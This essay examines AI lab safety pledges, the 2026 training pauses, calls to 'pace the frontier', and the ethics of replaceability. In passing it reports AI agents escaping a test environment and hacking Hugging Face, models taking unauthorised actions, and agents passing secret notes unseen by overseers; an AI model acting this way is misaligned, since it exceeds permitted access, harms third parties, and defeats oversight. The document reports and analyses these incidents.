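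The Chinese labs Z.ai and Alibaba had no published frameworks, but both got a D−, higher than xAI. The institute attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety. Regulation may therefore set a minimum level of safety that a lab falls below when its leader is free to ignore safety and does so. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only a few labs in each country.

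The labs differed much less on pausing development, the most demanding promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and no lab got better than a D+ for existential safety. So leaders seem to have considerable freedom over testing, transparency and safety staff, but much less over whether to stop while others continue. We would also expect this from recruitment incentives, because the prospect of losing some researchers can justify better testing but not a long pause.

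### Competition or bad design?

Some of the RSP's promises have survived competition. Anthropic kept its third-level protections, even though they cost it money and annoyed customers. On 26 February 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, risking billions of dollars. Unlike a pause, the refusal didn't require Anthropic to stop improving its models while its rivals overtook it. Mowshowitz is more hopeful about labs taking a stand now than about promises to take one later.

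Bad design explains more of the failure. Anthropic based the higher levels on what would make the risk low, without knowing whether any company could meet them, and set no limit on how long a pause might last. Suppose a pause costs a lab $1 billion a month and breaking its promise would cost $3 billion in lost trust. The lab has a reason to keep the promise for up to three months, but no longer. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had crossed a threshold, and its board could change the rules. Even Habryka, one of the policy's harshest critics, thinks the original version was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it.

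By then the policy had produced better protections at Anthropic and given other labs and governments a model to copy. But the part that would have made a lab stop had not become an effective law. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, which leaves most of that decision to them. If Anthropic had promised a delay of a few weeks and let an outsider decide when it was necessary, competition would have given it much less reason to back out.

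## What did the training pauses and slowdown pledges of 2026 show?

About six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training without making a deal with each other. Between those events, Anthropic had argued that one lab pausing alone would do little good. The summer and autumn of 2026 are therefore a partial test of whether a lab can slow down by itself and what happens if it does.

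### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic set out its position on slowing AI development in a 4 June report on recursive self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's research institute, wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. Clark told CNN that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz reported.

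However, Clark and Favaro didn't propose that Anthropic slow down alone. *What's Happening Now* quotes a passage in which they wrote that one lab could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less", because it would change who was in front without starting the wider discussion they wanted. They thought a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. They expected checking to be difficult, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a lab that cheated could take the lead.

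Critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, said the company wanted people to talk about "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, the former Trump official, complained that Anthropic warned of the end of humanity and then raced ahead.

Anthropic was right that a pause would have changed who led. It released Claude Fable 5 five days after the report, and OpenAI had almost caught up a month later, so a three-month pause that summer would have given OpenAI the lead. How much this matters depends on how differently the two labs behave. The Future of Life Institute gave both a D+ for existential safety that summer. If those grades are fair, an OpenAI lead would have changed the risk very little.

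The case for one lab pausing alone relies mostly on indirect effects. Suppose Anthropic stopped all capability research for three months, moved everyone to safety work, let outsiders verify this and publicly asked its rivals to do the same. The announcement might alarm governments more than any essay could. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. A pause would also put pressure on Hassabis, who had said he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Labs six months behind could not take the lead in three months.

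Opponents reply that a lab can do this only once, because it has less to offer after it has fallen behind, and that the chance of starting a global pause is very low. Whether that chance is too low depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the chance that pausing alone leads to a joint slowdown, *B* the benefit to the world if it does, and *C* the harm if it doesn't and a careful lab loses its position. The pause is worth it when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). That threshold is 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

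The two sides also disagree about how much a pause would hurt a lab's business. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and supporters of a pause hope customers would respect a pause too. But a long pause would leave customers with an ageing model, whereas the Pentagon dispute didn't make Claude any worse.

Nobody tried the full version in 2026. The pauses that did happen were shorter and covered only part of each company's work.

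### Two labs stop some of their training

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests.

These incidents prompted the employee petition "Pacing the Frontier", which eventually had 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. OpenAI and Anthropic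 endorsed the petition within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and product work continued. Both companies blamed reinforcement learning for part of the problem, because a model that learns by trial and error to earn rewards may discover that cheating or hacking earns them too.

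OpenAI also stopped because it had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra, which took no part in the July attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its published safety framework committed it to pausing development in that case until it had worked out further protections. A promise made in advance therefore helped to stop some work at a frontier lab, although OpenAI itself rated the model and decided when to resume.

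Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later. It had stopped using riskier reinforcement-learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly suspended its own. When it announced the pause, it had resumed most of this training, but some risky environments were still on hold pending a manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Nolan found that those moves had started in April, so they weren't purely a response to the July incidents.

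OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it halted both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | Several weeks | Eleven days |
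| What stopped | Some training, including the largest planned reinforcement learning | Riskier reinforcement learning and cybersecurity tests on unreleased models | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | Lower-risk training | Product launches |

The September pause didn't interrupt OpenAI's business. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the company launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was still in force.

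### Did rivals gain ground?

There is no sign that either lab lost its place. OpenAI set a record on Epoch AI's index after its August pause. Anthropic beat that record in November, and OpenAI matched the new score within days.

But the index could hardly have shown a loss. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is worth about half a point, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model can be nearly six points wide. The two leading labs both paused that summer, each because of its own incidents, so neither had a clear chance to overtake the other. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were five to six months behind in August. Even if OpenAI had made no progress for two weeks, those three labs would have closed only about a tenth of the gap.

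The 2026 training pauses show that a leading lab can stop some training for a few weeks and remain a leading lab. They provide much less evidence about the effects of a pause of three months or a year.

The safeguards OpenAI added could slow it more than the pauses did. According to the company's blog post about them, they increase the computing needed for some parts of training by 20% on average. If that applied to all its research, the same chips would do about 17% less work, equivalent to losing two months a year. The true figure is lower because the increase applies only to parts of training. But unlike a two-week pause, the slowdown lasts as long as OpenAI keeps the safeguards, and rivals that don't adopt them avoid it.

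The same incidents led to both the petition and the pauses, and the two labs had practical reasons to stop. Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Some people in the industry credited the petition for the pauses, and it may have made them easier to announce, since a company that had just endorsed "pacing" could present a pause as keeping its word. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

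### 12 September

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been progressing drastically faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents with the same faults might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked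 computers.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, including offices, badges and laptops, so they could check whether the lab kept its safety commitments. Government supervisors sometimes work this way inside banks. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News reported that Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI.

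Musk reposted the essay the same day with the words "Dario is right". Altman had also backed it by that afternoon (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He later said that AI would still progress rapidly, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

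### Why did they agree so quickly?

Amodei's essay was the immediate cause, but his rivals were already moving toward caution. Days earlier, OpenAI had published a statement that supported working with other labs to decide when to slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". That same week it delayed Astra's launch to strengthen its safeguards. Musk had been warning about AI for more than a decade.

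The contrast with June also suggests that events mattered more than persuasion. Anthropic had already called for a shared way to slow down, and its rivals hadn't quickly agreed. Between June and September, OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, and Anthropic reported that people had tried to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, who studies AI and national security, lists both among the causes, along with growing public worry as more people used AI and more scientists warned about it.

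Amodei's main personal contribution was probably to turn a general alarm into a specific proposal. A chief executive can easily agree that AI should go slower, but people can later check whether a lab has given outsiders a badge and a laptop. Because Anthropic had committed first, Altman could match it without asking who would move next. Without the essay, OpenAI would probably still have supported slowing down in general, but it seems less likely that it would have promised embedded evaluators that weekend.

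Self-interest may have played a part. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "currently winning that AI race", and whoever is ahead benefits if everyone slows down together. Karpf accepts that the industry needs slowing but doesn't think the people who profit from it should set the pace. Musk and Hassabis had a different reason to agree, since their labs were months behind and a slowdown by the leading labs would help them catch up.

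However, competitive position doesn't predict who agreed. Meta was about as far behind as SpaceXAI, yet Zuckerberg opposed what Musk supported. Their views about the danger probably explain more of the difference, because Musk has long considered AI a threat to humanity and Zuckerberg is much more optimistic.

The leaders also had little to lose by agreeing. Nobody had to stop anything on 12 September, and each leader could hope that the others would slow down more. Hassabis had even less to lose. He no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his support didn't commit the lab to anything.

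### Zuckerberg and Huang disagree

Zuckerberg argued that labs did not need to coordinate. He wrote that every lab had both a duty and a reason to go no faster than was safe, and could act on that by itself. He said labs already faced "significant liability" for any harm they caused. If caution is in each lab's own interest, the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and each can be cautious without a promise from the others.

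The summer's pauses give his view some support, since two labs stopped risky training without any agreement, but they did so after losing control of their agents. Liability also becomes less effective as the possible damage grows. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most $1.5 trillion, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to be careful. Victims might not be able to sue at all if the damage were severe enough to destroy the courts.

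Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the market forces are already there" and that the industry needed no new laws. He thought each company should wait to release a product until it was confident that the market would appreciate it. Market pressure works best when the people at risk are customers, who can stop buying. Hugging Face was the victim of an internal OpenAI test rather than of a product it used. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the labs, and a slower race might reduce demand for those chips.

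Other leaders liked the idea of slowing down but objected to who was proposing to organise it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but said that a handful of entities shouldn't control the effort and that it needed to include other countries and universities.

Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July petition and warned in his comment that future AI would require "unprecedented measures". He also wrote that such measures would work only if they were international, and that carrying them out badly could make things worse, so he may not have disagreed with Zuckerberg about a deal among American labs. If he did disagree, it made no visible difference. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes and decides its position, so this is one of the clearer cases in which it mattered who ran the lab.

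### An accord and a lawsuit

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled, Basu reported.

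Meta and Nvidia both signed the accord. Their leaders had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, so they presumably didn't think they were accepting one. Because the accord left out speed, the subject of Amodei's essay, it brought in the companies that had resisted.

A stricter agreement would face a legal problem because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to make fewer or slower products, which would deprive customers of the benefit of competition. A company may still decide to do so alone. On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public exchange on 12 September, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. The lawyers also traced the coordination back to the July petition, according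 to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to a lab slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their argument is close to Zuckerberg's.

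Similar behaviour isn't enough to prove a conspiracy under American law, and three people publicly praising an essay falls short of an agreement to delay particular models. The suit may well fail for that reason, but it could still discourage the labs from making a more useful agreement. Agreeing on a date, a speed and a way of checking would make the slowdown much more credible, but it would also create much better evidence of a deal. Antitrust law therefore makes it safest for a lab to slow down alone, which is also the hardest kind of slowdown to justify to investors.

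Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a lab can let evaluators in or pause its own training without permission but may need permission to promise a competitor that it will train more slowly.

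### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't finished.

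Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. It also introduced a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

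These steps go further than the summer's pauses, because Anthropic took them without an emergency and without waiting for a rival. They are also somewhat inconsistent with its June argument that one lab acting alone accomplishes much less. But Amodei still rejects a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes the new measures as first steps towards a law he wants Congress to pass for every lab.

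The proposed law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using one internally, and before they sell it. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

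### Is 14 days trivial?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, objected that a 14-day wait is trivial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors.

The rule also delays research by much less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did, waiting *w* days to use it sets research back by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days of progress at the new speed.

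| Wait | New model makes research 25% faster | New model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days |

If Anthropic trains a model like this every three months and each speeds up research by 25%, the 14-day wait slows its research by about 3%, so Häggström's objection is right about the overall pace. The rule becomes more important if self-improvement accelerates, because it slows research more when each model helps more than the last and when new models arrive more often. If Anthropic could train one every two weeks, the wait would apply almost all the time.

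Amodei argues that even a short wait is useful because it stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Two weeks gives evaluators some time to notice a model that cheats or hides what it's doing before it helps to train the next one. It's doubtful that this is long enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been leaving each other secret notes for months before OpenAI noticed.

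The six-week postponement is harder to dismiss. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, which matches Epoch AI's figures. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in November, so a six-week delay could put Anthropic clearly behind. But the next model may be delayed by less than six weeks, because Anthropic can use the time to run experiments and improve its current models, including stronger ones it hasn't released.

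Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a disaster, though other news may have moved the price. AI stocks fell in September when leaders of four labs called for the whole industry to slow down.

In the first week of December, it was still too early to tell whether rivals would slow down too or take advantage. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, which wasn't an encouraging sign.

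### Which pledges bound anyone?

A pledge limits a lab only if someone can check whether the lab has kept it and can force the lab to comply. The 2026 pledges differ more in how verifiable they are than in how enforceable they are.

| Pledge | What it limits | Who can check | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July petition | Nothing yet | Nobody needs to | Nobody |
| OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models | Development without further safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI |
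| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy, not speed | The evaluators | The lab, which lets them in |
| White House accord | Nothing about speed | Auditors and boards | Nobody |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research use of new models | Evaluators, if they have access | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's postponed training | One model's start date | Evaluators, if they have access | Anthropic |

Every promise that affects speed depends on the company that made it. The promises also bind leaders weakly, because Altman or Amodei would now be embarrassed to abandon them. That can help for a few months, but Anthropic accepted the embarrassment when it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

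Embedded evaluators could partly change this. METR's November report on how much Anthropic had sped up gave outsiders a reason for the slowdown that didn't depend on Amodei's word, but Anthropic had removed some of the evidence before publication. Evaluators can publicly report a lab's broken promise only if the lab lets them.

The word "pacing" made it easier for rivals to agree, but it also let them do very little. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given country. To check that, people need to name the level and estimate the date. Altman's looser definition requires only that progress be slower than it could have been, so a lab can add some monitoring, call this pacing and still go faster than the year before.

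### Leaders as coordinators

The leaders of four competing labs agreed within a day that the industry should slow down, and two of them promised to let outsiders watch, which no government or academic had achieved. But two and a half months later, the labs still had no joint limit on speed, partly because of the antitrust suit and partly because each lab has to trust all of the others.

In Grace's stag hunt with a 50% chance of catastrophe, a lab should hold off only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. With four rivals whose decisions are independent, it would need to be about 95% sure of each one, because 0.95⁴ is about 81%. A single lab that openly declines can therefore make the others keep going. Zuckerberg declined in public, and nobody could verify what the other labs would do.

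Leaders were most effective at steps that each could take alone and others could copy. Amodei offered evaluators access, and Altman matched him without a signed agreement. A six-week delay could spread the same way, but a lab would give up much more by copying it, and Altman has less reason to match it if Google or Meta won't. For a longer slowdown, the leaders will probably need the government to make their rivals join in. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with American regulation, which could bind Zuckerberg as well as the leaders who already agree.

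## Does being replaceable excuse taking part?

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a New York Times interview that The San Juan Daily Star reprinted, he said that part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

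Hinton also mentioned this excuse to Lazarus of The Spectator, but added that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked great. That is a separate defence, and lab leaders who warn of a catastrophe while building AI can't use it, because it depends on not having known how dangerous the work was.

Someone who offers an excuse usually admits that an act was wrong and asks for less blame, while someone who offers a justification denies that it was wrong. Hinton seems to have meant an excuse, but lab leaders who say the world is safer with them in the race are offering a justification. A rival would probably need some months to replace one of today's labs, so "somebody else would have" is only partly true of these leaders. Even if it were completely true, they would still need to explain why that makes taking part acceptable.

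### George and his keener colleague

The standard example comes from Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find a job, and his wife's work puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will otherwise go to someone with no scruples who would advance the research faster. He admits that he wants George there partly to keep the other man out.

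Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they would probably tell George to accept. Williams thinks this would be wrong. On the consequentialist view, George is as responsible for what his colleague would do as for his own actions, because George could prevent it. Williams argues that this leaves out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does".

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended consequentialism but was uneasy about the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he pointed out that this excuse would cover even a hired killer, since someone else will always be willing to do the work.

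Glover doubts that the common reply to George's older friend, "What if everyone did that?", helps. If every chemist accepted weapons work, the result would be terrible. But George is deciding what to do when someone equally qualified will accept if he refuses. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if they all refused. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be good if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.

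Glover puts more weight on the side effects of accepting. If George refuses, he might find more useful research to do. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. These effects could be tiny for an unknown scientist with a family to support, but they would be much larger for someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Lab leaders are more like Russell than George, since their refusals attract press coverage and they don't need the salary.

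### The difference a replacement makes

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applied similar reasoning to ordinary careers. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have the job would save nine. By taking the job, the charity worker saves one extra life a week, not ten.

This comparison is incomplete, because the person who doesn't get the job will do something else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that the effects continue down a chain, as each person who takes a different job displaces somebody from it. Including the next step, the effect of taking a job is:

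*(your effect in the job − your replacement's effect in the job) + (your replacement's effect elsewhere − your effect elsewhere)*

Suppose George's job lasts two years. His research would add 3 units of harm a month, and his keener colleague's would add 5. If George takes the job, the colleague goes to another weapons laboratory and adds 1 unit a month more than whoever would otherwise have worked there. If George declines, he has no effect elsewhere.

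If George accepts, his work causes 72 units of harm and his colleague's causes 24, for a total of 96. If he refuses and his colleague starts immediately, the total is 120. George therefore prevents 24 units of harm by accepting, half of what a simple comparison between the two men would suggest.

Now suppose the laboratory would take some time to fill the job, and the colleague would work at the other laboratory until it did.

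| Months the job would stay empty | Harm if George refuses | Harm if George accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 108 | 96 |
| 6 | 96 | 96 |
| 9 | 84 | 96 |
| 12 | 72 | 96 |

If the post would stay empty for more than six months, George does more good by refusing, even though his eventual replacement is much worse than he is. An AI company can keep working for a while without a chief executive, so an empty post matters less there. George's case is closer to that of a whole lab that stops, which a rival might take three to eight months to replace. With these invented numbers, that range includes the six-month point at which refusing becomes the better choice.

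George's other options matter too. If he could do 1 unit of good a month in another job, refusing would be as good as accepting even if his colleague started the same day. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example where being replaceable is a reason to leave. Four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and five are available. If one of the five could single-handedly save ten other people instead, that person should do so. If other labs would bring the benefits of AI nearly as soon, a talented founder might do more good with work that nobody else would do, such as safety research that earns no money.

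Few people who say they are replaceable have worked out whether they are. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours helped popularise the idea of replaceability, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it warned that much more detailed analysis is needed to show that someone has little impact because they are replaceable. It suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. It also noted that people who suit a job unusually well are probably not very replaceable. That should include anyone who has built a leading AI lab.

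### A careful person in charge

The best consequentialist argument for running a lab is that a worse person would otherwise have the job, as George's older friend argues. In the invented case of Lab A, a careful chief executive has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and the deputy has a 4% chance. If the careful person refused the job to avoid being involved, the deputy would take it and everyone else would face twice the risk.

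MacAskill makes this argument about an altruistic engineer who joins a petrochemical company to earn money for charity. If she refused the job, the company would hire someone who cared less about the climate, so her work doesn't increase carbon dioxide emissions overall and might even reduce them. People threatened by climate change would want her to take the job if they were well informed. People who might die in an AI disaster would presumably also want the most careful candidate in charge, if they could tell who that was.

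MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for a harmful organisation has to explain why people admire Schindler.

But Schindler did good partly by being bad at his official job, and the older chemist wanted George for the job because he lacked zeal. A lab leader who hopes to influence the industry by staying ahead has to build better models than the competition. If those models are dangerous, success adds to the danger unless the leader's safety work reduces it by more. Schindler's example therefore gives much more support to a leader who holds a lab back than to one who is trying to win.

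In another of Williams's examples, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but he objects that consequentialists find the answer obvious.

Jim's case is a poor guide to a lab founder's, even though a leader who expects reckless rivals to build dangerous AI may feel a lot like him. A founder chose to enter the race, may become very rich, and has to guess what rivals would do, whereas Jim came to the town by accident, gains nothing by accepting, and knows what will happen if he refuses. Williams acknowledged that examples like his can hide how people got into a situation and what other options they had, and both omissions weaken the comparison with a founder.

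### Integrity and complicity

If George must give up his opposition to chemical weapons whenever someone keener wants the job, other people's plans determine what he does with his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates his actions from his deepest convictions.

The integrity objection applies to fewer lab leaders than it might seem to. MacAskill points out that integrity gives people a reason to refuse a job only if they have a deep commitment against doing it. Altman and Amodei want powerful AI to exist, provided they can make it safe, so the objection is weaker against them than against someone who thinks nobody should build it and builds it anyway.

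Taking a job one objects to can still be a way of acting on a conviction. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Karl Marx. But Engels's work did little to strengthen capitalism, whereas a successful lab leader might bring about the outcome they fear.

Glover worries that people who insist on keeping their own hands clean make others suffer for it. He retells a story from Dostoevsky about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel tries to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks people can admire the character of someone in Jim's position who refuses to kill and still think that refusing was the wrong decision.

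Someone who knowingly helps with a harmful project shares responsibility for it, even if it would have gone ahead anyway. A getaway driver is still guilty if the robbers had another driver waiting. This helps explain why people respect Rotblat for leaving the Manhattan Project, although his departure had no visible effect on its schedule. The head of a project bears more responsibility than a junior member because the head decides what the others work on.

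Williams also objects to people who blame others for their own decisions. If the captain told Jim that his refusal left the soldiers with no alternative, the captain would be lying, because Jim can't make Pedro shoot. Hinton made a similar claim about Google when he told Lazarus that once Microsoft had ChatGPT, Google had to release its own products and "There was no choice." But Google could have kept its own chatbot private, though that would have had drawbacks.

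If the danger is as great as lab leaders say, a large reduction in risk seems more important than one person's wish not to be involved. Complicity matters more once that person has taken the job. If the lab then causes a disaster, its leader owes the victims an explanation, and saying that a rival would have done the same isn't enough.

### Probably no difference

People who say their actions make no difference often mean that a difference is unlikely. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses the example of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm. But each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer, so on average each purchase makes one more chicken suffer.

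A race between four equal labs works the same way. A leader who withdraws will most likely delay nothing, but the expected delay is still four months.

Kagan's argument depends on customers not knowing where the trigger is. Customers who knew the butcher had sold only seven chickens from the crate could buy one without affecting any other chickens. A lab that is far behind two evenly matched leaders may be in a similar position, because one of the leaders would get there first without it.

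Some harms also have no single act that triggers them. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

Kagan accepts that such cases are harder for his theory, and the philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that he had dealt with them too quickly. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* suggests that there may sometimes be no fact about whether one person's contribution had any effect. Labs may cause this kind of harm when they pressure each other to hurry. No single product launch makes the race dangerous, and it would be hard to say which one went too far.

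### When every lab has the same excuse

Suppose five lab leaders each think powerful AI is too dangerous to build unless others are already building it. Each justifies continuing by pointing to the other four, and if this excuses one of them, it excuses all five. Yet together they build something that none of them would have built alone.

Parfit argues against this excuse with a simpler case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but both clearly acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act which makes no difference can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

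This fits competing labs better than it fits George. George's colleague would do the weapons research only if George refused, so only one of them would do it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both building frontier models. If each released a model that was enough to cause the same disaster, neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

In another of Parfit's cases, someone kills a man without doing anything wrong. A poisoner has tricked the man into drinking something that will soon kill him painfully. A bystander can save another person's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, and that only the poisoner harms the man, because the bystander would not have acted without the poison.

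The bystander is innocent only because he wouldn't have killed the man if the poisoner had done nothing. A lab leader who believes dangerous AI is coming because of reckless rivals will feel like the bystander, but he can blame his rivals only if he would stop when they did. Hassabis has said he thinks he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

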